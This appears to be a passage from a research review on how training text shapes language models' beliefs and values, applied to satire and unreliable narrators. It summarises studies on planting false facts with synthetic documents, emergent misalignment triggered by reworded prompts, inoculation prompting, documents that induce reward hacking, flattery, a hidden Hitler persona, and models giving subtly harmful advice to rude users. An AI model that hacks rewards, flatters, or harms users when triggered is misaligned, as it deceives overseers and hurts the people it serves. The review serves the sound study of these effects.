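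*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared how prompting and training affect a model's factual beliefs. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B one false claim at a time, from a set of 24. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one version, they put the claim in a persuasive prompt. In another, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

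Both the prompted model and the trained model used the false claims in practical tasks. When a second model argued against a claim over four turns, the prompted model often abandoned it. The trained model usually kept it, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried training models to accept whatever facts their prompts contained. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the claims when challenged repeatedly.

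These experiments concern facts, not values. If values behave similarly, a misreading that a model absorbs in training could affect many more answers than a misreading in a prompt, and it could be much harder to correct by argument.

### Warnings that a document is false

The most obvious protection is to tell the model that a text should not be taken literally. Slocum and colleagues tried this by starting every invented document with a notice that the document was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified the false parts.

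The notices weakened the model's belief in egregious claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. The model could therefore interpret the warning correctly when it read a document and still absorb the claim in training.

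The researchers got much better results by fine-tuning the model on conversations whose prompt labelled the claims false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model did not treat the claims as true. They suspect the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a conversation.

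If satire works similarly, labeling a text "satire" might help little with a plausible deadpan piece like Defoe's, where a label is most needed. The comparison is loose because the invented documents supported each false claim in thousands of different ways, and few satirical claims are repeated that often.

A model may be able to learn during training which sources to discount. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. Each definition of an alias began with one of two meaningless tags, which stood for two sources.

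1. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model saw definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did.
2. In the second stage, it saw new definitions with both tags but no questions, so nothing in this stage indicated which tag to trust.
3. The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag.

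The dataset covered 4,000 people with six questions about each, and the researchers repeated the experiment 20 times. They describe the differences as small but significant. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It disappeared when the tags no longer predicted which definitions were right.

When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained.

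Slocum and colleagues found no comparable effect of reputation. Replacing the people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference to how well the model absorbed the claims. This is compatible with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result, because they had first taught their model that the tags mattered. A model might similarly learn to absorb less from The Onion if the rest of its training data regularly contradicted The Onion's stories. That would help with invented facts, but there are no correct answers to check a satirist's values against, and an anonymous pamphlet names no source for the model to discount.

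### Bad examples with an innocent explanation

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user could make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. In one control, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that the request explained the code without implying bad intentions.

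This control closely resembles the problem of irony, because the model learned to produce the same words and only the apparent reason for them changed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reran it with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained seven copies on the class version and seven on secure code, then sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

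With ordinary wording, both groups gave almost no misaligned answers. The researchers then reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, adding a remark about preparing materials for a class. The GPT-4.1 copies trained on insecure code now gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. The older GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. The innocent explanation in the training requests had prevented general misbehaviour in GPT-4.1, but some remained when questions resembled those requests.

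Harmless training text can also cause misalignment if the model disbelieves it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong. By analogy, training a model to give a satirist's absurd opinions as its own answers might be risky, even if the model knows they are absurd. Satire in ordinary training text is different because the model predicts the words as part of a document.

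### Inoculation prompting

In 2025, two teams turned the idea of an innocent explanation into a general technique called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave that instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the model afterwards used Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the instruction to the Spanish half made it answer reliably in French.

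The same method worked for a model trained on insecure code. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added to every training example, the model still learned to write insecure code but became much less misaligned on other subjects. A similar-looking prompt that did not mention any fault in the code did not reduce the misalignment. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

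Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique in four settings:

- *Coding.* Every training solution cheated by working only on the test case shown. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems correctly than it had before training.
- *Restaurant reviews.* In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambience always had high scores. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost by relying on this pattern.
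- *Flattery.* The training data praised users for correct mathematics, which also taught the model to agree with wrong answers. Most prompts that told the model the user was right reduced this.
- *Abuse.* The training data consisted of 24,000 posts with persuasive but toxic replies. Four of the five prompts made the model's later replies less abusive than a request for politeness at the end did.

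An instruction that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection when the researchers used it in training. Correlations between the amount of bad behaviour drawn out and the protection gained ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. But wording could matter a great deal. In the flattery test, one prompt became much less effective when the researchers told the model to "respond", instead of "behave", as if the user's solution was right.

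Inoculation prompts also don't always work. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format, along with about 3,000 ordinary answers. Without an inoculation prompt in training, models asked for their name in that format said Hitler 31% of the time. When the training included the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time, but the other three did so more often.

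Restoring the training prompt brought the rate to nearly 100% in the models where inoculation had worked. Some of these models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) similarly concludes that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default, but that the behaviour can still be elicited.

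A title page, an introduction or a satirist's name might work as a natural inoculation prompt. If Swift's name already leads a model to predict the words of a heartless economist, training on those words may change its general behaviour less. The model might still produce them in a setting that resembles *A Modest Proposal*. Deadpan satire without such cues would lack this protection, as would a passage copied without its source.

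### Documents that describe bad behaviour

Training a model on text that only describes a behaviour can change how the model acts. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers had a model write two sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Anthropic's model Claude often hacks rewards and the other a world in which it never does. Neither set contained worked examples of hacking.

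The researchers further trained several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks meant to elicit cheating. The table shows results for the two most capable models.

| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents saying Claude hacks | After documents saying it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL (an internal model) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The models therefore moved towards whichever behaviour the documents attributed to Claude, though two of the smaller models did not fully fit the pattern. The XL model also reasoned about earning reward more often, in 7.3% of its answers after the first set and 2.2% after the second, up from 0.5% before. Hu and colleagues think the second set increased this reasoning because some of its documents argued that following the user's wishes is the best way to earn reward. A text that discourages an action can apparently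 still make the thinking behind it more common.

The experiment used far more text on one theme than a satirist could write, about 150 million tokens for the first set and 92 million for the second. Realistic further training removed nearly all of the most harmful effects and weakened the rest. The documents were also about Claude, whereas nothing in Swift's pamphlet suggests that the model is the speaker.

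### Stories about human characters

A model can also pick up behaviour from stories without any AI in them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short invented stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help insulted the helper, who then gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice 0.9% of the time when insulted.

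In another experiment, the stories only implied the attitude. The characters gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their posture and gestures suggested that they disliked the work. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides similar evidence. A model could therefore learn the wrong belief from a narrator like Huck, whose guilt after saving Jim expresses a view of slavery that the novel rejects.

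When helpful characters in the stories had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, the model more often adopted the helpful characters' habit. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a related result. Behaviour that a model learned under an assigned persona spread more widely to other settings if the model had first been trained to respond under that persona as it would by default.

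If this preference extends to literature, polite and helpful narrators may be more dangerous than crude bigots. Mr. Biggott and Archie Bunker are rude and dismissive, so a model trained to be helpful might take little from them. Swift's speaker is polite and eager to be useful to the public, and Stevens is a professional helper who puts his employer's wishes before his own judgement. A model might find them much easier to imitate. This is speculation, because the training stories were short, had no clear plot and were not meant to resemble novels.

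### The nearest work on satire and fiction

None of these experiments used literary satire, and no published study seems to have trained a model on satire or unreliable narrators and then measured its values. The experiments show that framing can change what a model learns from the same words, and that a warning the model understands when reading a text may not protect it when it is trained on that text. They don't establish how much satire affects a language model's values, or whether the effect is large enough to notice.

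*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares versions of BERT, an early language model, trained with and without fiction. It finds that fiction significantly affected the text the model produced, especially how it generated characters. This comparison cannot separate a satirist's influence from any other novelist's.

The closest link to satire comes from research on emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers searched a model for patterns of activity that make it behave badly when strengthened. Several of the ten strongest patterns involved sarcasm. One responded most to long passages of sarcastic bad advice in the training text, and another to sarcastic quotations from fictional characters. The researchers think that fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow area may activate patterns like these, along with one for a toxic character,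 and so make the model misbehave more generally.

The finding is partly reassuring, because it suggests that the model had learned to represent sarcastic bad advice as a distinct way of speaking. But a model can apparently adopt that way of speaking in its own answers, where no author means it as a joke. The research does not show that satire caused the misbehaviour. To test that, researchers could adapt the *Story Imprinting* method of writing dialogue first and adding narration afterwards. They could train one model on stories in which the narrator admires a cruel speaker and another on the same dialogue with a narrator who mocks him, then compare how the two models treat people.
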